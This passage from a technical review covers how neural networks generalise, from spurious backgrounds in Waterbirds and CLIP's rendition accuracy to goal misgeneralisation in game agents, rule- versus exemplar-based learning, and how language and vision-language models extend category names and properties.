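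How much the exceptions in a training set help depends on how easy they are to recognise as well as how many there are. *Mind the Tail* (2026) trained networks on selected parts of Waterbirds, where the exceptions are pictures whose bird and background are mismatched. Worst-group accuracy was 52.3% with a random selection and 63.7% with a selection that had a larger share of exceptions. With the same group shares as that second selection, choosing the easiest pictures gave 64.0%, but choosing the hardest gave 52.2%, no better than the random selection.

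### Waterbirds in 2025 and 2026

The older methods still do well on the original benchmark. Sagawa and colleagues introduced one of them, Group DRO, for neural networks. It trains on whichever group currently has the highest error, so it needs a group label for every training picture, while last-layer retraining needs these labels only for the small balanced set. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 91.6% for Group DRO and 92.3% for last-layer retraining.

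Models that never trained on Waterbirds do much worse. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested a version of CLIP without further training by having it match each picture to a description. The model scored 75.3% on average and 47.2% in the worst group. Two corrections that need no labelled pictures raised the worst-group score to 59.2% and 64.9%. The paper's own method makes the codes less sensitive to backgrounds, and it worked almost equally well whether the bird matched the background in 95% or 100% of the training pictures. CLIP's codes therefore probably already contained the type of bird.

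*SpurLens* (2025) found significant gaps between pictures with and without the usual background in every vision-language model it tested. But it also explains why Waterbirds suits these models poorly. The link between bird and background was built into the Waterbirds training set, which these models never used. They may also make mistakes because a bird pasted onto a forest looks odd. The gap therefore shows that the models have a problem with such pictures, but it is weaker evidence that they rely on backgrounds in ordinary photographs.

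### Does CLIP succeed because it has seen similar pictures?

CLIP recognises objects in sketches and paintings far better than networks trained on ImageNet do. It could be extending a name such as "cat" to things that look unlike any cat it has seen. But its training pictures come from the web, which has many sketches of cats, so it could also be matching each test picture to a very similar training picture.

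Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by removing training pictures that were similar to the test sketches. They measured similarity by the cosine between embeddings from a pretrained CLIP model. For each sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet and removed every web picture that was more similar to the sketch than the ImageNet picture was. The remaining training set was therefore no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is. They then trained a CLIP model on it from scratch.

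The deletion removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures and lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP kept roughly 85% of its advantage. A similar deletion for a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions lowered accuracy on that collection from 72.9% to 69.5%.

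Similarity did affect accuracy. Before any deletion, CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest training picture had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate in the training set. But the closest matches explain only a small part of CLIP's lead over ImageNet networks.

The deletion left many other sketches in place, and Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed how much these matter in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, then trained classifiers on them to sort the whole web collection. They found that at least 6.4% of the supposedly corrected training set from 2023 consisted of renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million pictures that the classifiers had marked as natural, and compared it with CLIP trained on 57 million drawn at random.

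| CLIP training pictures | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 57 million drawn at random | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Models trained without renditions were about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition sets as models trained on a random sample, and this ratio changed little as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say this result directly challenges their earlier conclusion.

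The two sets of results are compatible, though. CLIP still recognises test sketches when the pictures most similar to them are removed from its training data, but it does much worse when all sketches are removed. It may learn what cats look like from photographs, learn how sketches differ from photographs by seeing other objects, and combine the two. The 2023 experiment doesn't prove this, because less similar sketches of cats could have remained in the training data. A direct test would remove every sketch of a cat and keep the sketches of everything else.

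The 2023 experiment's similarity measure also comes from a CLIP model, so it may partly reflect shared captions. The experiment removed pictures that were similar in both content and style, so we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy was due to each. The 2024 comparison separates the two better because its classifiers sorted pictures by style, mostly by whether the pictures kept fine texture.

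### New category or new appearance?

Some systems have a detector that flags unfamiliar pictures for a person to check. We can test whether the detector responds to category or appearance by comparing a sketch of a known category with an ordinary photograph of an unknown one. A detector meant to find new categories should flag the photograph and pass the sketch.

Older test sets didn't separate new categories from changes in appearance, because their new categories often came from other sources and so looked different as well. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, took 31,807 photographs of 637 new categories from the larger collection that ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes come from. They removed categories that were broader or narrower versions of known ones (such as frozen dessert, when ice cream is known) and pairs that people can't tell apart, such as violins and violas.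 They also removed all living things, because the collection groups them inconsistently, so the test doesn't measure how networks handle new kinds of living things, such as birds.

They applied nine detectors to 13 convolutional networks. Each detector gives a picture a familiarity score. The table shows the percentage of the time that a picture of a known category scored higher than a photograph of a new one, where guessing would give 50%.

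| Detector | Known category, ordinary photograph | Known category, rendition | Known category, sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 79.8 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Max-Cosine | 80.7 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

The first detector, which is the simplest, uses only the probability of the network's top answer. On ordinary photographs, no newer detector beat it by as much as one point. On sketches, every detector fell below 50, and the newer ones fell further. The nearest-neighbour detector, which compares a picture's code with those of training pictures, rated a photograph of a new category as more familiar than a sketch of a known one about 74% of the time.

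Yang and colleagues tested whether the sketches were easier to flag only because they were further from the training pictures than the new categories were. Three newer detectors were still better at flagging renditions of known categories than photographs of new ones when both were equally far from ImageNet, as measured with codes from a separate network that had learned without labels. Yang and colleagues also zoomed in on a picture of an ostrich. The network remained 98% confident that it was an ostrich, but the picture's ViM score fell from above those of 99% of the new-category pictures to above those of only 62%.

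Networks trained on ImageNet misclassify most renditions, and a detector is useful when it flags a picture the network is about to get wrong, so this behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake. When Yang and colleagues counted only correctly classified pictures as familiar, the simplest detector scored 76.8 on sketches. Familiarity in these networks follows appearance more than category, partly because their ability to recognise the category also depends on appearance.

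### Agents rewarded for two cues at once

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns which actions bring reward. The reward takes the place of a label, and several cues can coincide with it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It could still avoid obstacles and enemies, so it had kept its skills but was heading for the wrong place.

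Exceptions in training helped here, as they did with digits and vehicles. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made agents go for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also separated colour from shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. This looks like a preference for colour over shape, similar to the one Scimeca and colleagues found in image classifiers.

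Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined that preference by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Most agents again chose a yellow gem over a red line. But many chose the line when it was green, although the agents' training differed only in their random starting weights and the mazes they practised in.

This happens because the agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either grid, but one that uses only the red grid can't see a green line, and vice versa. On a black background, about half the agents favoured a red line and half a green one. Those that favoured green also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, and this accounted for 56% of the variation between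 agents.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the behaviour comes mostly from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. That choice can't fully explain the behaviour, because a yellow gem is just as bright in the green channel as a green line. An agent that used only that channel would see both objects, so something else, probably shape, must have made it choose the line. The agent may detect objects by colour and then use shape to choose which one to approach.

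The variation between agents also makes a single training run poor evidence of what a training method produces. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed. Exactly one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

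## Do networks follow a rule or compare with remembered examples?

An agent that heads for a yellow gem instead of a red line prefers colour to shape, but this doesn't show how it uses colour. Colour alone might decide where it goes, or it might be one of several ways in which an object can resemble those that brought reward before. In *Distinguishing Rule- and Exemplar-Based Generalization in Learning Systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) treat which cues a learner prefers and how it uses them as separate biases. The first, feature-level bias, is a preference for one cue when several fit the training data, and the earlier sections on texture, colour and backgrounds were mostly about it. The second is a bias towards either rule-based generalisation, which relies on the few features that define the category, or exemplar-based generalisation, which relies on overall similarity to remembered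 examples.

Tests of this distinction measure which feature a new label follows. Like the earlier tests of visual cues, they don't pit a label against appearance. The distinction still matters for property extension, because if a network relies on overall similarity, the blackbird's dark colour will count towards "bat" even when beaks have separated every bird from every bat in training.

### One test object, three training sets

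In Dasgupta and colleagues' example, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The learner sees one of three training sets, none of which contains a green circle, and then has to name a green circle. The table shows what two idealised learners would answer if colour and shape were equally easy for both to learn.

| Condition | Training objects | Rule-follower | Exemplar-comparer |
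|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Either, equally often | Either, equally often |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | Either, equally often |

Under cue conflict, a colour rule and a shape rule fit the training data equally well, so only a bias towards one feature can decide between them. In the zero-shot condition, both training objects are diamonds, so only colour distinguishes them. The green circle shares its colour with the green diamond and has nothing in common with the other diamond.

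The two learners differ under partial exposure. Diamonds now include both daxes and feps, so a rule based on shape fails, and the rule-follower uses colour and calls the green circle a dax. The exemplar-comparer is tied, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. The purple diamond doesn't break the tie because it shares neither colour nor shape with the green circle.

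Dasgupta and colleagues derive two measures from accuracy on the green circle, counting "dax" as correct:

feature-level bias = accuracy after cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar-versus-rule bias = accuracy after zero shot − accuracy after partial exposure.

The first measure is negative if the learner relies more on the feature that doesn't define the category. The second is zero for a learner that follows a rule and 0.5 for the learner in the table that compares new items with remembered examples.

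Many learners fall between these extremes, as a short calculation shows. Suppose two objects have a similarity of *r* if they differ in one feature and *r*² if they differ in both, where *r* is between 0 and 1. A learner that fits the training labels exactly (+1 for dax, −1 for fep) with a weighted sum of similarities gives the green circle a score of

*r* after zero shot, *r*² after partial exposure, and 0 after cue conflict.

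With *r* = 0.9, the extra purple circle lowers the score only from 0.9 to 0.81. With *r* = 0.3, it lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.09, and a little noise could then produce the wrong answer.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested a learner of this kind, called a Gaussian process, on points in a plane. Its exemplar bias grew as they shortened the distance over which similarity counts. A linear classifier showed no exemplar bias, because it can only draw a straight boundary. The bias appeared when they also gave the classifier the product of the two features, which lets it treat each combination separately. Adding a penalty that pushes weights to zero removed the bias. Small neural networks fell between the linear classifier and the Gaussian process, and wider ones were more exemplar-based.

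### People, film reviews and faces

Dasgupta and colleagues didn't test any people, but they expect from earlier research that people would call the green circle a dax after partial exposure. After cue conflict, they expect people to call it a fep, because people tend to extend names by shape.

The available human evidence fits this expectation but doesn't quite test it. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2012 experiment by Casale and colleagues in which people sorted simple patterns. People could apply the rule to patterns well outside the range they had practised on if it was easy to put into words, but failed to generalise if it wasn't. The new patterns had new values of familiar features, which is closer to the zero-shot condition than to partial exposure. Researchers also disagree about whether people have a separate mechanism for rules.

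For text, Dasgupta and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, an older design for processing sequences, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In place of shape, they used the presence of the word "film", which occurs in about half of all reviews, equally often in positive and negative ones. In the partial-exposure set, half the reviews of one sentiment contained "film" and none of the other sentiment did. They then tested the network on reviews of the other sentiment that contained the word.

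The network classified 84% of the test reviews correctly in the zero-shot condition, 30.1% after partial exposure and 19.7% after cue conflict. It did well when the reviews contained a word absent from its training data, but much worse when that word had appeared in training reviews of the opposite sentiment. The exemplar-versus-rule bias, which is the drop in accuracy from zero shot to partial exposure, was 0.54.

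That figure probably overstates how far the network compares reviews with remembered examples. In the dax example, colour is always visible and always right, so shape adds nothing. A small network often misreads the sentiment of a review, but in the partial-exposure set the word "film" always indicates the same sentiment. A learner that made the best use of that training set would therefore rely on "film" and fail the test too. Comparing networks with an ideal classifier, as Hermann and colleagues did for shortcuts, would help to show whether a network fails because it compares reviews with remembered examples or because it uses the most reliable cue in its training set.

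Dasgupta and colleagues also trained image networks of 18 sizes on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "male" and "mouth open". In each of six pairs of attributes, one defined the category and the other was the distractor. Accuracy was never reliably higher with partial exposure than with zero shot. The gap between the two conditions depended on which attribute was easier to learn, but a line fitted across the pairs still predicted a gap when both were equally easy to learn. Network size made no difference.

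Partial exposure also creates a correlation of 0.58 between the distractor and the label, so the gap might only reflect networks' known reliance on spurious features. To rule this out, Dasgupta and colleagues built other training sets with the same correlation, and the gap largely disappeared. But those sets included the combination that was supposed to be new, which made up an eighth of the training pictures for the faces. The improvement isn't surprising, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that one exception in a hundred can be enough for a network to learn the core feature. The comparison shows that a single correlation isn't enough to characterise a training set, but it doesn't isolate the effect of exemplar-based generalisation.

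### Why rare combinations suffer

Real datasets often resemble the partial-exposure set, because some combinations of common features are rare. CelebA has few blond men, for example. Dasgupta and colleagues left blond men out of training and then tested a small network on them.

| What the network learned | Training without the distractor | Training with partial exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a person is male | 75.1% (no blond people) | 60.2% (blond women added) |
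| Whether a person is blond | 68.2% (no men) | 49.8% (non-blond men added) |

A network trained to recognise men using only pictures of people who weren't blond did fairly well on blond men. It did worse when the training pictures also included blond women. The added pictures were consistent with what it would otherwise have learned, but blond men now resembled the blond women in training as well as the other men. A waterbird in a forest is a similar case, because most of the forest pictures in training show landbirds.

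Dasgupta and colleagues think this matters for fairness, because adding varied data can harm the group that is still missing. But they kept the total number of pictures the same in every condition. Deleting the blond women from a fixed collection would also leave fewer pictures to learn from, which could cancel the gain.

Following a rule isn't always better than comparing with remembered examples. A rare combination may really be different, and a learner that applies one rule everywhere will then get it wrong. For example, a learner that has learned that birds fly will be wrong about penguins unless it remembers them as exceptions.

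### Examples in the prompt and information in the weights

The networks discussed so far stored what they learned in their weights. Transformers, the design behind current language models, can also learn from examples in a prompt without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) applied the partial-exposure test to both kinds of learning.

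They first trained small transformers from scratch on artificial items. Each item was a list of 64 numbers, 32 for each of two features, so that neither feature was favoured from the start. To test learning in the weights, they trained a network on three of the four feature combinations, with fixed labels, and then tested it on the fourth. The network classified the fourth combination by the defining feature every time, in all ten training runs.

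To test learning from the prompt, Chan and colleagues first trained a network on sequences in which items and labels changed each time, so that it had to use the examples to answer. The item it had to label always belonged to a class already shown in the sequence, so following a rule and comparing with examples worked equally well. The researchers then put three combinations in the prompt and asked about the fourth. The network split its answers equally between the two labels whose items shared a feature with the fourth, as the exemplar-comparer does in the table. The prompt also included a third label, attached to unrelated items, to check that the network wasn't guessing.

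Learning in the weights is not always rule-based, since the networks for reviews and faces also learned in their weights. One likely reason for the difference is that Chan and colleagues' defining feature was as easy to read as the other feature. This can't fully explain the difference, because Dasgupta and colleagues' small networks were partly exemplar-based even on points in a plane, where the two features were also equally easy to read.

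Chan and colleagues changed how the transformers used the prompt by changing their training. They trained one on partial-exposure sequences in which the correct answer always followed the defining feature, and it followed this rule completely on new items and labels. This shows that the architecture doesn't force a transformer to compare examples. But this transformer was trained on the same task it was tested on, so the result is weak evidence that training on ordinary text would have the same effect.

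Chan and colleagues also tested a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) trained on web text. In one prompt, they told the model that a red triangle is "hib", a blue square "fep" and a red square "hib", then asked it to name a blue triangle. The colour rule gives "fep". Because the model might favour colour anyway, they also ran a control without the red square, so that matching by colour gives "fep" and matching by shape gives "hib". The model favoured colour in the control, so they measured rule-following as the change from that baseline.

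The largest model was partly rule-based: it relied on colour more often than in the control when colour defined the names, and on shape more often when shape defined them. A model with 7 billion parameters was less rule-based, and one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly as if it were comparing items with examples. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns and that only larger models learn them, though three models are limited evidence for a trend. Transformers trained on artificial items did not become more rule-based when they were made larger.

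On a different kind of test, models can do better with facts in the prompt than with facts learned through further training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts in one of these two ways. When the facts named fictional celebrities first and described them afterwards, the further-trained model almost never picked the right name from a description, while the model with the same facts in its prompt nearly always did. This tests whether a model can use a fact in reverse, not which feature it uses to assign a label. The prompt helped very little when all the model knew about a category was the broader category it belonged to.

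### Shape, colour and word order

Vision-language models allow the same objects to appear as pictures or as descriptions. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, photographed toy blocks of ten shapes in four colours, from several angles, and tested Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Claude on three tasks:

- In the one-category task, the model saw three objects of the same shape and colour with an invented name, and had to say whether the name also applied to an object that matched only in shape or only in colour.
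- In the two-category task, it might learn that a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and then have to name a yellow cube.
- In the odd-one-out task, it chose between an object with a unique shape and one with a unique colour, with no names involved.

The score was the share of choices by shape minus the share by colour. Overall, the models chose by shape more often than by colour. In both naming tasks, all three models had a stronger preference for shape when given pictures than when given descriptions. Gemini showed the same pattern in the odd-one-out task, but Claude relied on shape more when given descriptions. GPT-4o's results differed in the same direction as Claude's, but the difference was not reliable.

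Word order also mattered: the models went by shape more when the description put shape first ("an object that has shape cube and color red") than when it put colour first. Allen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models may have picked up a habit of human speakers, who tend to mention what is relevant and sometimes put the most distinctive feature first. A text-only test therefore partly measures the effect of wording, because rephrasing a description can change which objects get a name.

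Word order is unlikely to explain why Chan and colleagues' language model preferred colour. They averaged over four phrasings, two of which put shape first, and found broadly the same pattern in each.

All three tasks leave the right answer open, so they measure feature-level bias and can't show whether a model follows rules. A further experiment with Gemini came closer to showing this. When the three named objects varied in colour but not in shape, Gemini extended the name somewhat more readily to objects of the same shape, as a rule-follower would. Allen and colleagues call these results noisy and inconsistent.

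### What newer tests add

The models in these studies are now several generations old. More recent work includes some newer models, although it changes the test as well.

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, gave invented names to 90 objects, from ordinary chairs to things that don't exist, and altered each picture in up to 20 steps. Five vision-language models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated from 1 to 7 whether the altered object could share the original's name. Thirty people rated 800 of these pairs of original and altered objects. For both people and models, removing parts, adding parts or bending the shape lowered the ratings most, while changing the colour or background had much less effect.

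The models gave much higher ratings, however. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. Some of this difference may come from a tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues showed pairs of completely different objects to one model, Qwen2-VL, it still gave a 6 in 30% of cases.

By the last step, people also rated wholly new objects about two points lower than familiar ones, even though both had invented names. The models' ratings hardly differed between the two. Tür and colleagues suggest that people expect a familiar kind of thing to survive changes to its surface, while models' ratings mostly follow visual similarity. That would bear more directly on Gelman and Markman's question than anything else in these naming tests. But the program that altered the pictures was worse at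 changing familiar objects, so those may simply have changed less.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) tests rule learning on a grid where a cell's next value depends on whether an odd or even number of its neighbours are switched on. Switching any one neighbour reverses the answer, so the patterns most similar to a new one all have the opposite answer. The paper proves that several similarity-based methods must fail on the held-out cases, and finds that a small transformer can succeed. The data are artificial, so the result doesn't show how transformers usually generalise.

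In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on a text version of partial exposure. In one example, the prompt defines four word endings: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It also includes made-up words with three of the four combinations of size and number, such as "zud-or-um" for one big zud. The model then has to form the word for many big wugs. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

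Eight models clearly favoured the answer that follows the definitions, six clearly favoured the copied answer, and three were in between. Pythia-12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the definitions, which counts against a simple link between size and rule-following. However, the tests differ, because the prompt here includes the rule and Chan and colleagues' models had to infer it.

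Yang and colleagues also tested copies of the model OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in training. They blocked its access to parts of the prompt and measured how its preference changed. At first, the ending of the closest example had the most influence. Between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens (pieces of text) into training, the requested value, such as "many", became more influential. But the model didn't pick the right answer from four candidates more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, or write the answer without being given candidates until about 3.6 trillion.

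## Can a word carry a property to things that look different?

Someone who had never seen a picture labelled "bird" could still say that a photograph of a crow shows a bird if they recognised the crow and had read that crows are birds. The word "crow" would connect the picture to what they had read. An image-only network can't make this connection, but a vision-language model might, because it usually contains a language model trained on text that includes a great deal about crows.

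Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* by connecting an image encoder to a language model. The encoder, DINOv2, turns a picture into lists of numbers and had learned from pictures without captions or class names. The language model, Qwen3, had learned from text. A projector, which is a small two-layer network, converts the encoder's numbers into the kind of input the language model normally gets from words. Xu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector.

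They trained the model on photographs of 1,216 kinds of object, with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a crow in this image?" In the strictest version, they withheld all 53 hypernyms, the names of broader categories such as "bird" and "vegetable". They then showed it new photographs and asked, for example, "Is there a bird in this image?"

The score is macro F1. For each of the two answers, yes and no,

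F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the model's answers of that kind that are correct, and *R* is the share of questions with that correct answer that the model gets right. Macro F1 is the average of the two. In the test for "mammal", the correct answer was yes to 332 questions and no to 149. A model that always said yes would score 41, and one that tossed a coin would score about 48. Xu and colleagues use the score for always giving the commoner answer as their baseline, so a model can beat the baseline and still be guessing.

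With the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the model scored 78.4 on the withheld category names, against a baseline of 39.2. Versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters also did better than chance. When Xu and colleagues replaced the language model's learned representations with random ones, the projector still learned to answer questions about crows and koalas, but the model scored close to chance on the withheld names. The knowledge that crows are birds must therefore have come from text. Using an encoder trained on captions as well as pictures did not significantly improve the results.

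### What if "crow" means a kayak?

Xu and colleagues then trained the projector with the wrong names, which they shuffled in two ways. Shuffling within categories kept bird names with pictures of birds, but gave "crow" to penguins, for example, and "cardinal" to eagles. Shuffling across categories gave "crow" to kayaks and "cardinal" to hummus. If the language model simply applies the rule "if it's a crow, it's a bird", both versions should work equally well, and after the second shuffle the model should say that a photograph of a kayak contains a bird.

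Each category's visual coherence is the average cosine similarity between the DINOv2 embeddings of its pictures. Coherence averaged 0.27 with the correct names. Shuffling names within categories didn't change this, since each category kept its pictures, but shuffling them across categories lowered it to 0.12.

| Names used in training | Score on withheld category names (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
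| Shuffled within categories | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across categories | 50.0 |

The smaller models showed the same pattern. Calling a penguin a crow didn't hurt their performance, but calling a kayak a crow reduced it to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models apply what they have learned about a category only when pictures of its members also resemble one another, rather than as an arbitrary rule.

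Across the 53 categories, visual coherence predicted how well the models trained with the correct names recognised a category (*t* = 3.34), but how well the language model had learned the category from text did not (*t* = 0.05). Knowledge from text was still necessary, because the models with random representations failed without it. The language models may have learned most categories well enough that the remaining differences didn't matter. Broad categories such as "animal" also tend to be less visually coherent than narrow ones, and could be harder to recognise for other reasons.

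### Is the language model or the projector responsible?

Another explanation for the failure is that an incoherent set of names is harder for the projector to learn in a way that generalises. The experiment's design makes this explanation more plausible. The language model's weights never change, and at test it receives only one picture and one question, so it can't check whether this "crow" looks like the pictures called "cardinal" or "parrot". The coherence of the names can therefore affect its answer only through the projector's training. If the projector turned a kayak into exactly the input it normally produces for a crow, the language model would treat the two alike.

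The projector is a small network, so it tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, such as the codes for kayaks and canoes. This helps when the names are correct, because the language model probably represents "kayak" and "canoe" similarly too. After the shuffle across categories, the projector might have to map kayaks to "crow" and canoes to "hammer". It could learn just enough to make the language model answer yes when the question mentions a crow, without reproducing whatever makes the model treat a crow as a bird.

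High scores on the trained names wouldn't rule this out, because the projector also learned those names when the language model's representations were random. It can therefore answer questions about crows without using anything the language model has learned about them. The coherence figures also come from DINOv2's codes, which are the projector's own input. A low figure means that the projector has to turn very different inputs into related words, which is almost the same as having a harder task.

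Xu and colleagues tried to isolate coherence by swapping whole categories. They picked five pairs of categories with similar coherence, such as birds and school supplies, and swapped the names of twenty kinds of object between the categories in each pair. The bird names now all went with pictures of school supplies, which still resembled one another. The model scored 51.5 on the withheld category names, compared with 57.5 for a model trained on the same pictures without the swap. The difference was not significant (*t* = 1.30, *p* = 0.19), and both scores were well above the baseline of 34.7. Xu and colleagues take this as some support for the role of coherence.

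But the result is much weaker than that baseline suggests. The questions were split almost evenly between yes and no, so guessing would score about 50. The swapped model was therefore barely better than chance, and the unswapped model was only seven or eight points above it. Dividing the 6-point difference by 1.30 gives a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 15, including a complete loss of the ability.

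The swap did not make the individual names harder to learn. The model scored 95.2 on them with the swap and 93.8 without it. Xu and colleagues don't report this score for the shuffle across categories, though it would help show how much harder that task was. A better test would repeat the swap with enough pictures for the unswapped model to score near 78 and check whether the projector's output for a renamed picture resembles its usual output for that name.

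In the 1986 triads, the name and the lookalike suggest different answers, but these experiments don't create that conflict. After the shuffle across categories, things that look like a kayak have names from many categories, so looks don't suggest any particular answer. After the swap of whole categories, name and looks agree again, since everything that looks like a crow now has the name of a school supply. A researcher could create a conflict by renaming only one kind of bird, for instance calling crows "canoes". If the model then said that a picture of a crow contained a boat, the name would have overridden a strong resemblance to other birds.

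### New facts about pictured animals

Xu and colleagues asked about a property that the language model already associated with crows, whereas the children in the triads had to extend a fact they had just heard. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) come closer to the children's task in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*. They told vision-language models, for example, that "all bears have the T9 hormone", then showed a picture of a bear and asked whether "this bear" has the hormone. Other versions of the statement began with "bears" or "some bears".

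The design follows a 2002 experiment by Susan Gelman and colleagues, in which adults and children aged four and over extended a property most readily after "all bears", less readily after "bears" and least readily after "some bears". Padmanabhan and colleagues started with ten models but used only two in this part of the study, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. Many of the others often failed to answer yes when asked whether all the objects in a scene had a property, even though all of them did.

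Both models showed the human order over 100 categories, half of them animate. After a bare plural such as "bears", they were less likely to extend a property when the category was inanimate. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the middle layers also represented "every bear" much like "all bears", and "certain bears" much like "some bears", so the order probably doesn't depend only on the particular words used. Padmanabhan and colleagues didn't test whether those representations cause the answers.

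However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the label from that of appearance, because the picture always shows a bear and the question always uses the words "this bear". A model can therefore answer from the text alone, and the order was the same when the researchers removed the picture and asked about "my bear". The results show that the models respond to how widely a statement applies, but not how they decide what it applies to. Testing that would require questions about "this animal" and some pictures of animals that look like bears but aren't.

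Before this experiment, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested whether the models could recognise the objects, and appearance had a large effect on the results. For each of 1,222 categories, they showed the models five pictures and asked whether each contained an object that wasn't there. For pictures of an aardvark, for instance, they asked about a cougar (chosen because people judge it similar), a panda (chosen at random from the same broader category) and stained glass (chosen at random from everything else). The table gives the percentage of categories for which a model correctly answered no for all five pictures.

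| Model | Similar thing | Same category | Random thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 26.6 | 52.2 | 78.0 |
| Molmo-7B | 71.6 | 88.0 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.4 | 91.4 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.5 | 92.1 | 97.5 |

Similar things caused the most errors of the three in all ten models. Many of these similar things also share a category with the pictured object, as cougars and aardvarks do. But random members of the same category caused far fewer errors, so category alone can't be the main reason. The similarity scores are based on human odd-one-out judgements, which may reflect meaning as well as appearance.

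In any triad with pictures, a model may misidentify what a picture shows. If it mistakes the blackbird for a bat and then predicts that the bird has a bat's heart, it may have generalised by category after getting the category wrong. A researcher would need to check how the model classifies each picture before interpreting its choice.

### Do text-only models use categories or similarity?

The same question arises in another form for text-only models, which have no visual input. A model that learns robins have some property might extend it to sparrows because both are birds, or because it represents robins and sparrows as similar.

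Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, showed pairs of arguments to people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked which argument in each pair was stronger. For example, "robins have property P, so sparrows have it" should seem stronger than "robins have property P, so geese have it". Like people, GPT-4 consistently chose the argument that linked more similar things. GPT-3.5 did not, and its answers often seemed to depend on the order of the two arguments.

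Similarity alone can't explain everything that people do in this task. Psychologists have found that "flies have property P, so bees do" can become weaker if we add that orangutans have it too, though adding orangutans doesn't make flies any less like bees. The similarity-coverage model, which Daniel Osherson and colleagues proposed in 1990, accounts for this by bringing in a category:

strength = *α* × (similarity of the conclusion to its closest premise) + (1 − *α*) × coverage.

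Coverage is the average similarity of a category's members to their closest premise, where the category is the smallest one that contains everything mentioned. Suppose *α* is 0.5, the similarity of flies to bees is 0.8, and the coverage of insects by flies is 0.7. The strength is then 0.75. Adding orangutans as a premise makes animals the smallest category, and flies and orangutans together might give a coverage of only 0.4. The strength then falls to 0.6, although the similarity term hasn't changed.

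In Han and colleagues' experiment, people showed this effect for birds and vehicles, but not reliably for mammals. GPT-4 showed the reverse for all three, and its explanations often treated any additional example as more support. It did better when the conclusion was about a whole category, such as all birds. This 2023 version of GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may not fail in the same way.

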